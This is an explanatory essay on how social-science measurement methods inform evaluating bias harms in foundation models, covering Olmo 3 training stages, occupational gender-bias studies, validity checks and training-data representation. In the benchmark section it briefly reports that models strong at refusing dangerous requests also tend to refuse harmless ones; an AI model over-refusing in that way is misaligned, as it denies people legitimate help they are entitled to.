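# How social science can inform the evaluation and mitigation of harms from foundation models

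## Inherited harms and the social sciences that study them

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses, such as answering questions, translating, summarizing medical notes or sorting job applications. The most familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn mostly from human-written text. Along with grammar and facts, they learn the social patterns in that text, including which jobs people associate with which sex, whose dialect people treat as correct, and which groups rarely appear. Sociologists, linguists, psychologists, economists and political scientists studied such patterns long before language models existed, and their methods can help establish whether a model causes harm, whom it harms, and at what stage of its development the harm began.

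### How developers make a foundation model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, divides work on a model into six stages: collecting and curating data, pretraining, post-training, building the model into a product, deployment, and monitoring after release. Commercial developers seldom publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in the United States, has published them for its Olmo 3 family of models, including figures for the early stages.

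In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion web documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots. Their filters removed spam, adult sites, documents that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and documents that a language classifier did not recognize as English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates reduced this to 9.7 billion. The team then sorted the documents by topic and quality score and decided how much of each kind to use. They raised the share of science and software well above its natural level. In the scheme they use as an illustration, the lowest-scoring 40 percent of documents are dropped and the top 5 percent appear seven times. Adding scientific papers, computer code and an encyclopedia brought the final mix to about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

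In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. This process repeats across the whole mix, and developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

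Post-training shapes a model's behavior. For the chat version of Olmo 3, it had three steps: training on examples of good answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that a program can check. A company then builds the model into a product with a chat window, content filters and perhaps web search, releases it, and keeps adjusting it in response to what users do.

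### From a regularity in text to a tendency in output

Suppose a base model must continue the opening "On a typical day, the plumber ...", and that in its training text such sentences continue with "he" nine times for every "she". The model's prediction error is smallest when it gives "he" a probability of 0.9 and "she" 0.1, so training pushes it toward those probabilities without any programmer writing a rule about plumbers.

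Generating text can exaggerate the pattern. The software usually draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, but the operator can favor likely tokens by lowering a setting called temperature (T). The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 0.7, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.96. If the software always picks the most likely token, it describes every plumber as a man.

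Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, ran this test on OLMo 7B, an ancestor of Olmo 3. They sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from the model's training text and counted the gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 of the 220 occurred more often with female words than with male words. They then collected over three million continuations of openings like the one above, from the base model and two post-trained versions. The base model's output closely followed the text but gave women a slightly smaller share. Changing the temperature and similar settings made little practical difference, so the sharpening described above explains little of that gap.

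A correlation in one finished model cannot show when the pattern arose. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured bias at checkpoints saved during training. In one model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most steeply within roughly the first 7 percent of pretraining, at about the time the model acquired basic command of the language. The preference was stronger for stereotypes whose words occurred together more often in the training text.

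### Three types of harm

A tendency is distinct from the harm it may cause. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby et al., 2022) reviews the computing literature and sorts the harms described there into five types, three of which matter most here.

A system causes representational harm when it stereotypes a group, demeans it or leaves it out. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that online searches for first names common among Black Americans brought up a larger share of advertisements with the word "arrest" than searches for names common among white Americans. Anyone looking up a prospective tenant or colleague would have seen these advertisements.

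Allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly denies people jobs, housing, credit, care or other goods. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, give the example of models that recommend less prestigious jobs to speakers of marginalized dialects.

Quality-of-service harm means that a system works less well for some groups than for others. The multilingual training collection mC4 gives a model 2.7 trillion tokens of English to learn from but, by the figures that Ziems and colleagues cite, only 600,000 of Javanese, the first language of tens of millions of people. Models also do worse for speakers of nonstandard English dialects at tasks from translation to answering questions.

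These types of harm overlap. Poor service at work can cost someone wages, and a stereotype about who looks like an engineer can keep someone from getting an interview. Researchers also disagree on the list of types. According to *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025), researchers on generative systems often group poor service, stereotyping and denigration together as representational harm, which Shelby and colleagues would not do, so two studies of "representational harm" may cover different harms. Naming the specific harm is still useful. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of image generators, argues that the vague label "algorithmic bias" obscures who bears the consequences, and Blodgett and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2020 after reviewing 146 papers on bias in language technology.

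### Harms inherited from data and harms that arise later

Inherited harms are those that researchers can trace to patterns in a model's training data or to choices in pretraining, such as Olmo 3's English-only filter. Other harms arise in post-training, because the people who write and rate model answers bring their own norms to the work. These people are rarely representative of the public. Among the volunteers who built OpenAssistant Conversations, a public collection of such ratings, 89.1 percent identified as male and the median age was 26. Still other harms arise only when a model is used. A wrong guess about a worker's sex does little damage in a short story, but it does much more in software that fills gaps in personnel files.

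Developers can use the distinction to decide where to intervene, but it is hard to apply. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025), for example, sorts harms by stage of development and lists bias under both training data and model output.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tried to separate the effects of different training stages by experiment. They had four checkpoints of Olmo 3 (the base model and one after each of three post-training steps) write short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, from prompts that didn't state the worker's sex. A second model then classified the sex of each character. Compared with the base model, the odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first step, 2.77 after the second and 3.14 after the third. (If the base model had written about women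 half the time, the last figure would mean 76 percent.) The ranking of occupations remained stereotypical, with carpenters and mechanics least likely to be women and secretaries and nurses most likely. This suggests that the stereotypes about particular jobs were inherited and that later training produced the general shift toward women.

The cause of the shift is unclear. In the example answers from the first step, female words were only 7.7 percent more common than male ones, and mentions of the 15 occupations leaned male. Some of the shift may also come from the test, since the base model received a text to continue and the later checkpoints received an instruction. This difference cannot explain the rise between the first and third steps, though the margins of error for those two steps overlap.

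Post-training also introduced a difference between stories about men and stories about women. When the prompt did state the worker's sex, each step made the stories about men considerably more varied in content. The first step increased variety much less in stories about women, and after the second and third steps these stories were not reliably more varied than the base model's.

These results do not fit easily with the other two studies. Yahia and colleagues conclude that post-training leaves bias largely unchanged and that effective remedies must therefore act during pretraining. But they compared the probabilities that a model assigns to pairs of prewritten sentences, whereas Gadhia and colleagues counted what appeared in text that models wrote freely. Post-training may well change free writing more than it changes those probabilities. The findings for base models also differ. The one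 that Thaler and colleagues tested wrote about too few women, while the Olmo 3 base model wrote about a higher share of women than the American labor force contains in nearly all of 84 occupations.

One possible reason is that pretraining data now includes text generated by models. Late in the training of the Olmo 3 base model, Ettinger and colleagues used a further 100 billion tokens, more than half of which they label as synthetic. Some of this text came from chat models that other companies had already post-trained. For instance, GPT-4o mini rewrote Reddit discussions as quiz questions. A habit from one company's post-training can therefore enter another company's base model through its training data. Neither study of occupations tests whether this explains the reversal.

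### Why inoffensive output can still do harm

Many of the harms above don't involve the slurs and insults that developers put much effort into stopping models from producing. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model read a short biography and named the person's occupation. When only the first name was changed, the model tended not to identify a pastor correctly if the name was strongly feminine, or a dietitian if the name was masculine. Those examples come from just two biographies, but accuracy was also higher overall when the name fitted the stereotype of the job. The answers were all polite, and a reader who saw only one version of a biography would have noticed at most a mistake.

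Other harms become visible only when many outputs are counted. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all since superseded, used "she" in over 45 percent of completions about stereotypically female jobs and "he" in under 4 percent. The harm comes from millions of readers seeing almost no nurses who aren't women, rather than from any one sentence about a female nurse.

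Suppressing offensive text can add to the harm. Shelby and colleagues cite studies in which automatic toxicity detectors were more likely to flag text that merely mentioned disabled or LGBTQ people. A developer who relies on such a detector gets a model that produces less offensive text but also mentions these groups less often.

### What each discipline contributes

Sociologists study institutions, power and inequality. A sociologist looking at the plumber sentence asks why men hold most plumbing jobs, who writes the text on the web, and who benefits when a portrayal seems natural. Researchers who study algorithmic harm now use sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's term "controlling images" for portrayals that help keep a group subordinate.

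Linguists study how speech varies between groups and how listeners judge people by the way they speak. A dialect can reveal a speaker's background without any mention of it, so tests based on dialect can pick up bias that direct questions about a group miss.

Psychologists treat stereotypes as beliefs about what members of a group are like and which traits go together. Since people hide these beliefs or do not know they hold them, psychologists have built measures that do not depend on asking people what they believe. Economists study discrimination in decisions by sending employers matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually a name, and comparing the replies.

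Political scientists have long had to measure disputed concepts, such as democracy, and one of their frameworks separates four levels, from the broad idea to the final score. Measuring bias requires the same care. Suppose men hold 95 percent of carpentry jobs and a model makes 95 percent of its carpenters men. Thaler and colleagues measure the distance from an even split, so this model scores 0.45 out of a maximum of 0.5. Gadhia and colleagues compare output with labor statistics, which would show no skew in this case, though they add that the statistics are a reference point that models need not match. Whether the model is biased depends on how bias is defined, and more data about carpenters would not settle that.

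### Kinds of evidence

Many steps separate a sentence on a web page from an injury to a person, and each kind of study covers only some of them.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of training text | Count who appears, in what roles, and whose text the filters remove | What could a model have learned, and from whom? |
| Training experiments | Compare checkpoints, or train models on altered text | Does a pattern in the text cause the pattern in the model? |
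| Attitude tests | Present texts that signal a group without naming it | Does a model link a group with traits that direct questions fail to bring out? |
| Decision audits | Submit matched applications that differ in one signal | Does group membership change the decision? |
| Surveys | Put the same questions to people and to models | Whose views do a model's answers resemble? |
| Experiments on users | Assign people at random to biased or unbiased models | Does biased output change what people believe or decide? |
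| Trials of remedies | Measure a model before and after a change | Does the remedy reduce the harm, or only the score on one test? |
| Case studies of evaluation | Examine projects in which social scientists took part | What did their participation change? |

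## The theory of measurement: from a disputed concept to a score

As the carpentry example showed, a researcher has to decide what counts as bias before measuring it. Psychologists and political scientists developed measurement theory to guide such decisions about things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or ideology. It covers how to turn a broad idea into a number and how others can check the steps.

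### Four levels, from idea to number

The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier set out the four-level framework in *Measurement Validity* (2001) so that quantitative and qualitative researchers could discuss measurement in the same terms. In *Position* (2025), Wallach, Desai and colleagues adapted the framework to generative AI. They argue that testing a model for something like fairness or reasoning poses a problem that social scientists have worked on for more than fifty years.

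The background concept, at the top level, includes everything people mean by a word. "Democracy" can mean fair elections, civil liberties or economic equality, depending on the speaker. In the first step, systematization, the researcher narrows this to a systematized concept, an explicit definition tied to things someone could observe. For democracy, that might be whether a government has ever lost an election and left office. In the next step, operationalization, the researcher turns the definition into a measurement instrument, such as a rating guide, a classifier or a rule for adding up points. Applying the instrument to data produces the measurements, which are the fourth level. In the last process, interrogation, researchers work back up the levels, checking whether the measurements are valid and revising the instrument or the definition if they find a fault.

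According to Wallach and colleagues, people who build tests for AI models often go from a broad concept to a measurement instrument without first writing down a definition. A reader who distrusts the resulting bias score then cannot tell whether to dispute the meaning of bias or the quality of the classifier. A written definition also lets more people take part in the debate. Someone with a disability and no training in programming can object to a definition of demeaning text, but can do little with a classifier's code.

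### A worked example: text that demeans a group

Wallach and colleagues apply all the steps to one example, measuring how much of a chatbot's output demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demean." The researcher first picks groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then a definition. One candidate, from Su Lin Blodgett's doctoral thesis, covers text that has dehumanizing or offensive associations or that threatens people's sense of security or dignity. This definition is still too loose, because two careful readers could apply it to the same sentence and disagree.

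The researcher therefore looks in social psychology, sociolinguistics and anthropology for features of language that mark demeaning text. The example uses five: equating a group with an animal, calling for its members to be treated like animals, equating a group with an object, giving it the qualities of an object, and equating it with a disease or disorder. The indicator for each pattern is here the number of times it occurs in one output. To complete the definition, the researcher states how the indicators combine, which in this example is by addition.

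Annotators then have to find the patterns. They can be sociolinguists, who have practice at this, members of the groups, who know from experience what such language does, or crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Crowdworkers cost the least but may need the most training. All annotators need a guide with examples and counterexamples of each pattern, and the team needs pilot studies to find passages on which annotators disagree.

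Take three invented outputs. Output A is a joke that calls workers over 40 obsolete machines and twice mentions their rust. Output B is a story in which a character says that people with disabilities belong in pens. Output C uses a common slur for a woman and praises a wheelchair user as "inspirational" for going shopping. The annotators record these counts:

| Pattern | Output A | Output B | Output C |
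|---|---|---|---|
| Equates the group with an animal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls for animal-like treatment | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equates the group with an object | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the group an object's qualities | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Equates the group with a disease or disorder | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | **3** | **1** | **0** |

The model's total is 4, or 1.33 per output, and two of its three outputs contain some demeaning text. Suppose a rival model produces one demeaning phrase in each of three outputs. Its average is lower (1.0), but a larger share of its outputs is affected (100 percent against 67 percent), so a company could truthfully advertise either model as the less demeaning one.

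The choice of which outputs to measure matters as much as how the score is calculated. A developer who wants to know what ordinary users will see should sample at random from ordinary use, while one who is building a filter may prefer outputs that hostile users have provoked. Before release there is no ordinary use to sample. Reusing messages that people sent to an older chatbot doesn't solve this, because what people type depends on the system's previous answer. Developers increasingly simulate users instead, and then have to show that the simulated users behave like real ones. For this reason, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues extend the framework in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* so that researchers define the context and the metric as explicitly as the concept.

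### Seven checks on the score

Nobody has a list of true scores for demeaning text to compare the table with, so Wallach and colleagues describe seven lenses that each provide a different kind of evidence about validity.

Face validity is whether the definition, instrument and results look reasonable, which anyone can judge. A colleague who glances at the table will see that output C contains a slur but scores zero, so the definition is missing something. These judgments are quick but subjective, so a test also needs stronger evidence.

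A measure has content validity if its definition covers the important parts of the concept and its instrument follows the definition. People who know the subject are the best judges of this. Readers with disabilities might point out that calling a disabled person inspirational for an everyday act is itself demeaning, and that none of the five patterns covers it. They might also reject the use of linguistic patterns altogether, which would show that the concept is contested. Content validity also depends on how the indicators are combined. Output A, with its three jibes about old machinery, scores three times as high as output B, although many people would find B's call to pen human beings worse. If severity is part of the concept, simple addition is the wrong rule. A programming error that dropped one pattern from the sum would also weaken content validity, because the instrument would no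 longer follow the definition.

A measure has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from an already validated instrument for the same or a similar concept. The researcher might train a classifier to find the same five patterns. If its counts differ greatly from the annotators', one of the two instruments is faulty. A comparison with a measure of stereotyping is harder to interpret, because a mismatch could come from the definitions or from the instruments.

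Discriminant validity is whether the scores differ from measurements of something else, such as hostility. Demeaning text is often hostile, so we should expect some overlap, and there is no rule for how much is too much. A more precise check is to score text that is hostile but doesn't demean any of the chosen groups, such as a furious complaint about a printer, which should score zero.

A measure has hypothesis validity if its scores confirm something already known about the concept, for instance that demeaning text is a common cause of user complaints. It has predictive validity if its scores predict something outside the definition. Demeaning output often follows prompts that mention one of the groups, so a high score should help predict that the prompt contained such a mention. If either check fails, the researcher knows that something is wrong but not where. The supposedly known fact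 may also be at fault. If few users complain about "inspirational", a measure that correctly counts it as demeaning will track complaints less well than one that misses it.

Consequential validity, which the psychologist Samuel Messick proposed in 1987, concerns the effects of measuring something. Choosing three groups to measure gives the others lower priority. Annotators spend their days reading abuse, perhaps for poor pay. A developer who deletes high-scoring text may also delete useful answers, such as advice to a disabled person on writing about their own life. The other six lenses mainly concern whether a score means what its makers say, while this one concerns whether anyone should use the score, even if it is accurate.

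There is no general rule for how much evidence a test needs, but Wallach and colleagues hold that it should need more when the stakes are higher. A test that is valid in one setting needs to be checked again before it is used in another. They also warn against simply giving models tests that psychologists designed for people.

### The Norwegian salmon and after

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), by Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, was the first well-known application of these ideas to language models. It examined four tests for stereotyping, including the widely used StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Such tests use contrasting sentences, and a model counts as biased if it assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version. The study found that the makers of the tests often hadn't stated clearly what they were measuring and had relied on unspoken assumptions.

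Wallach and colleagues, who include Blodgett, attribute the problems with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs to a missing systematized concept. The benchmarks' developers gave a general definition of a stereotype but did not say how to recognize one in a sentence, so crowdworkers relied on their own ideas. They could disagree, for example, about whether a factually true generalization counts as a stereotype. A sentence that links Norwegians with salmon, as the study's title does, repeats a familiar association and demeans no one. If a test mixes such sentences with ones that link an ethnic group to crime, its total score has no clear meaning. Findings based on sentence pairs, like those of Yahia and colleagues on when bias arises during pretraining, are unreliable if the pairs are flawed.

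*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. Each paper introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, meaning a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers to 2,189, a language model screened these, and 29 specialists then selected and read the final 445. Of these papers, 78.2 percent defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8 percent of those definitions to be contested, so about 41 percent of all the benchmarks rested on a widely agreed definition. Evidence of validity appeared in 53.4 percent of the papers, and 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

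Sampling was another weakness. In 12.3 percent of cases the makers used only readily available data, and in another 27.0 percent they did so in part. The review gives the example of a mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how the model handles large numbers.

These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. Two reviewers read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Whether a definition is "contested" is also a judgment. The review left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. Even so, disagreement of this size could hardly turn 16 percent into a majority.

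A test can be good even if the paper introducing it omits the justification, so *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far when it concludes from the review that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks largely useless. The justifications that papers do give can also be weak. Bean and colleagues counted it as evidence when a paper merely suggested that its design better captured users' intentions. It is more useful to ask which claims a test supports, as they do in their close reading of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They find it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but less clearly valid as a measure of the broader skill of logical reasoning, since the problems also demand reading comprehension and arithmetic.

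### What happens when many models take many tests

Reviewing papers can reveal missing arguments, but someone has to run a test to find out what it measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labeled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal (declining harmful requests). They then set aside four benchmarks on which the best models scored barely higher than the middling ones, and four on which scores depended on answer format. One of the second four included an instruction to reply with a single word, although 52 of its questions had two-word answers. On those questions, 47 models scored zero.

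For the remaining 48, the team compared rankings. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, expresses how similarly two tests order the same models:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and the formula assumes no ties. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on one test and 2, 1, 3, 4 on another. The squared differences sum to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. Two tests of the same concept should have a high ρ (convergence), and two tests of different concepts should have a lower one (discrimination).

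Tests of ability converged. The average correlation between tests with the same label was 0.29 higher for abilities than for safety concepts. But, except for summarization, the ability tests did not discriminate. Tests of different abilities correlated as strongly as tests of the same ability, so a "reasoning" score and a "knowledge" score may largely contain the same information. Among tests labeled bias, refusal or safety detection, many correlations were near zero or negative. One safety distinction held up, between refusal and avoiding over-refusal (turning down harmless requests). The two correlated at −0.42, so models good at declining dangerous requests tended to decline safe ones too. Over-refusal tests evidently capture a failing that refusal tests miss, as their developers intended.

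Besides the rankings, Desai and colleagues analyzed individual answers using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer depends on the test taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. For pairs of benchmarks, the team predicted held-out answers twice, once with a single ability for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. If both benchmarks measure the same thing, using separate abilities should improve the predictions very little. The gain in accuracy, on a measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1, averaged 0.012 for pairs that shared an ability label and 0.032 for pairs that shared a safety label. For refusal paired with over-refusal, it was 0.062.

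Test design also shaped the results. Scores for gender bias and race bias from the same benchmark agreed far more closely than scores for gender bias from two different benchmarks, and the average gap was 0.72. A model's "gender bias" score may therefore depend more on the style of the questions than on gender. Desai and colleagues also report that tests graded by a language model resemble each other more than tests of the same concept do. But in this comparison, a language model graded all but one of the refusal tests and none of the reasoning or comprehension tests, so the effects of grading and concept are very hard to separate.

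### BBQ, the bias score that companies report

BBQ, which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, is a benchmark of questions about social situations. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is that the question can't be answered. In other items it does. Models are scored on accuracy, which is the share of correct choices, and separately on bias.

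A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype about men, or it may just reason badly. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 unanswerable questions right. All 20 of the first model's errors follow the stereotype, while ten of the second model's errors follow it and ten go against it. The models are equally accurate, but only the first has a consistent bias.

To see whether BBQ accuracy fits the concept of reasoning or bias better, Desai and colleagues averaged the absolute values of its correlations with reasoning tests and subtracted the same average for the other bias tests. The difference was 0.15 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. The difference was 0.12 among models released before October 2024 and 0.18 among later ones. The sample did not include the strongest models of late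 2026, but nothing in this trend suggests that the problem is going away.

The finding matters because developers rely on BBQ accuracy. The study lists eleven commercial model releases between April 2025 and March 2026, and developers reported BBQ accuracy for three of them. It was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. A model that reasons better can score higher without treating the groups in question any differently.

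That doesn't prove that BBQ accuracy contains no information about bias. Stronger models do better on most tests that have right answers, and the analysis does not remove this general advantage. The same procedure did keep OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, clearly under its own label (the differences for three kinds of ability ran from −0.62 to −0.52), so it doesn't classify every test as a test of ability. However, the bias tests are a mixed group, so a low correlation with the group is weak evidence against any one test. A model does well on some of them by treating everyone alike, and on others by distinguishing between groups where law or context calls for it. For the second kind, the instructions listed in the study told models to ignore protected characteristics, which works against what those tests are supposed to measure.

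Eight of the study's eleven authors also wrote the 2025 paper that proposed the framework, so the study isn't an independent test of their ideas. The team has published the models' answers and scores, so others can redo the analysis.

### Objections: habit, cost and delay

Wallach and colleagues answer several objections they have heard in conversation. One is that current tests more or less work and that everyone uses them. They reply that "more or less" is no longer good enough for systems in wide use, and that a standard process would make it clearer when two results are comparable. The disagreement among bias benchmarks supports the first point. The second is more limited than it seems, because two teams can follow the process faithfully, choose different definitions and end up with scores that nobody should compare, although they would at least know why the scores aren't comparable.

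Other developers object that they already check their instruments against labeled data. Wallach and colleagues reply that labeled data covers only one narrow kind of validity, and their reply holds up well for BBQ. Every BBQ question comes with a correct answer, so a developer can check whether a model chose correctly, but the labels don't show whether choosing correctly means being unbiased.

They answer the complaint that testing AI isn't social science by saying that people use these systems for human and subjective tasks. This is obvious for demeaning text and less so for mathematics, but even there they can cite a 2022 study by Razeghi and colleagues, which found that models' success on numerical problems was related to how often particular numbers appeared in their training data.

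Wallach and colleagues answer objections about cost less fully. They say that a team without the time or money to talk to social scientists can still use the framework, though consulting them is probably wise when the stakes are high. But annotators, pilot studies and comparisons with other instruments also cost money, and the paper gives no estimate. The benchmark comparison by Desai and colleagues offers a partial one. It took about 1,050 hours on advanced graphics processors, or roughly $3,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, before salaries and fees for commercial models. A later team could spend much less by running a new test on some of the same models and comparing the results with the published scores. These sums are trivial for a large developer but may not be for a small university group or a charity.

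Delay is a more serious problem, because models change quickly and tests become outdated. Desai and colleagues discarded four benchmarks because the best models no longer stood out, and had stopped collecting data on four others for the same reason. A team that spends a year validating a set of questions may find that they no longer separate one model from another. The framework's definition of demeaning text and its five patterns remain usable when a new model appears, so a team can limit the loss by keeping them and replacing the questions, although it must then validate the new instrument.

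Finally, people object that persuading the field to adopt all this will be a lot of work. Wallach and colleagues agree, but say that any other reform would be too. They compare their separation of definition from instrument to the design of the IBM System/360 computers in the 1960s, which separated a machine's logical structure from its physical construction. The analogy is only partly apt, because IBM could decide on a specification and hold its engineers to it, whereas no one has the authority to fix the meaning of "demeaning." Wallach and colleagues also don't compare evaluations designed with and without the framework, so their case for its benefits rests on argument and examples. They concede that better measurements don't automatically lead to better products or policies.

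### Which definition of harm is right

Adcock and Collier wanted researchers to separate problems of measurement from disputes about concepts. Results on the DecodingTrust-Fair benchmark show why disputes about concepts persist after measurement problems are solved. In this benchmark, a model reads a list of a person's attributes, including race, sex, age and education, and predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The score compares the share of people in each group whom the model predicts to be high earners, and a smaller gap counts as fairer.

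Desai and colleagues found that this benchmark is more closely related to knowledge tests than to other bias tests, by 0.14 (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.24). Its relation to knowledge is negative, so models that know more tend to look less fair. The likely reason is that accurate predictions reproduce the income differences in the data. If 30 percent of the men and 15 percent of the women in the data earn that much, a model that predicts these shares correctly has a gap of 15 points, and it can close the gap only by misjudging someone's income. An economist who uses the model to describe the labor market would call the gap accurate, while a woman whose bank used the same predictions to decide who gets credit could reasonably call it discrimination, even if both accepted every correlation in the study.

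Validity checks can still help with such a dispute by showing that a proposed definition leaves out something its supporters care about, or that a score measures something else entirely. The checks can also include people whom a definition overlooks, who may well disagree with one another. But they can't settle whether a model should mirror an unequal society or depart from it, or how far it should depart.

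Someone also has to decide how much harm is acceptable, and answer for that decision to the people whom a model's output describes. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities in AI from 257 papers, most published between 2017 and 2023. Of the fairness measures, 87.5 percent assessed a model or its output, and many of the 791 measures had little connection to where people experience the harm. Many also lacked guidance on what score should prompt a developer to change or withhold a system. An average of 1.33 demeaning phrases per output might be intolerable in a tutor for children but might not matter in a tool that historians use to study propaganda.

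## Studies of training text: who is represented and who is filtered out

Researchers can examine training text before anyone trains a model on it. But to judge whether the text underrepresents a group, they need an idea of what it should represent, and linguists have such an idea.

### A corpus as a sample of a society

In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) argue that every language model is a model of some variety of language. A variety is a population of texts, spoken or written, that people produced in similar circumstances. Linguists define it by who the speakers or writers were (dialect), what situation they were in (register) and when they lived (period). Twentieth-century novels by Scottish women are a variety, and so is English as a whole. A corpus, or collection of texts, is a sample from such a population, and the sample can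 be poor. A few transcribed conversations and emails from Great Britain, for example, are a very poor sample of British English.

Developers mostly take whatever text is easy to collect, rather than sampling from each group in a population as a careful pollster would. They rarely say which variety of language they want their model to represent. Grieve and colleagues describe two biases that can result, using terms from a 2020 paper by Shah, Schwartz and Hovy.

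Selection bias arises when a corpus contains little language from some groups. The model then predicts those groups' words less accurately and serves them worse, which is a quality-of-service harm. For example, a model trained only on American text would probably misunderstand a British driver who writes about putting a suitcase in the boot. Semantic bias arises from which words appear together. If a corpus often mentions an ethnic group alongside crime, the model learns the association and may repeat it to any user, which is a representational harm even if no one in the group uses the system.

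These two terms do not cover a group that few texts mention, whoever the author is. That omission is also a representational harm, even though no text contains anything prejudiced.

### African American English in web text

African American English (AAE), which many African Americans speak, has its own grammatical rules. "He be driving," for example, means that he drives habitually. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched for AAE in 12 public training corpora with a classifier that estimates a text's dialect from its words. The classifier labeled between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of documents as AAE, except in a collection of educational pages, where the share was even lower. These percentages are far below the African American share of the US population. Part of the gap probably exists because many people who speak AAE at home write web pages in standard English.

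The classifier for African American English (AAE) was trained on Twitter posts and performs poorly on other text. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts it had flagged in C4, a widely used web corpus. They found features of AAE in 44.7 percent of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0 percent of those above 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true share of AAE may therefore be less than half the reported share, unless the classifier also missed a lot of AAE. The annotators could not check for missed AAE because they read only flagged texts.

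The annotators thought that a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51 percent of the C4 texts with real AAE features. Most of these looked machine-made, and some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. About 12 percent of the C4 documents labeled as AAE shared a string of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. A model that learns from C4 is thus trained on very little AAE, some of it caricature. Deas and colleagues also report that 24.5 percent of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but the annotators agreed on this no more often than they would by chance, so the figure is of little use.

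### Wikipedia's missing women

Many developers train on Wikipedia and treat it as a model of good text. In *Ms. Categorized*, the sociologist Tripodi (2021) reported that women were the subjects of under 19 percent of the more than 1.5 million biographies on English Wikipedia. By June 2026, the share was 20.38 percent of 2,135,812 biographies, according to Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteers who write about women. In *Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models*, Davies, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) use this gap to argue that developers should understand how a source became unequal before they rely on it. Women are missing for several reasons, and the right response depends on those reasons.

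One is that few women in history had the chance to become famous. Koren (2025), in *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, counted the women on lists that Wikipedia's volunteers keep of the most important subjects. Women were 8.2 percent of the 110 people on a short list, 10.2 percent of 1,955 on a longer one and 16.8 percent of 14,645 on the longest. Extending the trend to two million biographies gives about 25 percent, so history would account for most of the shortfall from one half. Koren calls the extrapolation rather pseudo-scientific, and the community that writes the encyclopedia also drew up the lists.

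Wikipedia's rules exclude people whom earlier sources neglected, because a person qualifies as "notable" only if reliable, independent sources have covered them at some length. *Biographical articles in scientific literature* examined one kind of source, articles about people in scholarly journals, and found that women's share rose to about 20 percent by the 1970s and then stayed there until the data ended in 2014.

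Who edits Wikipedia also matters, and *Quality of Male and Female Medical Content on English-Language Wikipedia* cites studies in which 85 to 90 percent of editors identified as male. Tripodi attended 15 events at which volunteers wrote women's biographies, and interviewed 33 people. Editors said that others quickly proposed deleting their new articles, and that they found the deletion debates hostile and avoided them. One preferred to write about dead women because they attract less notice.

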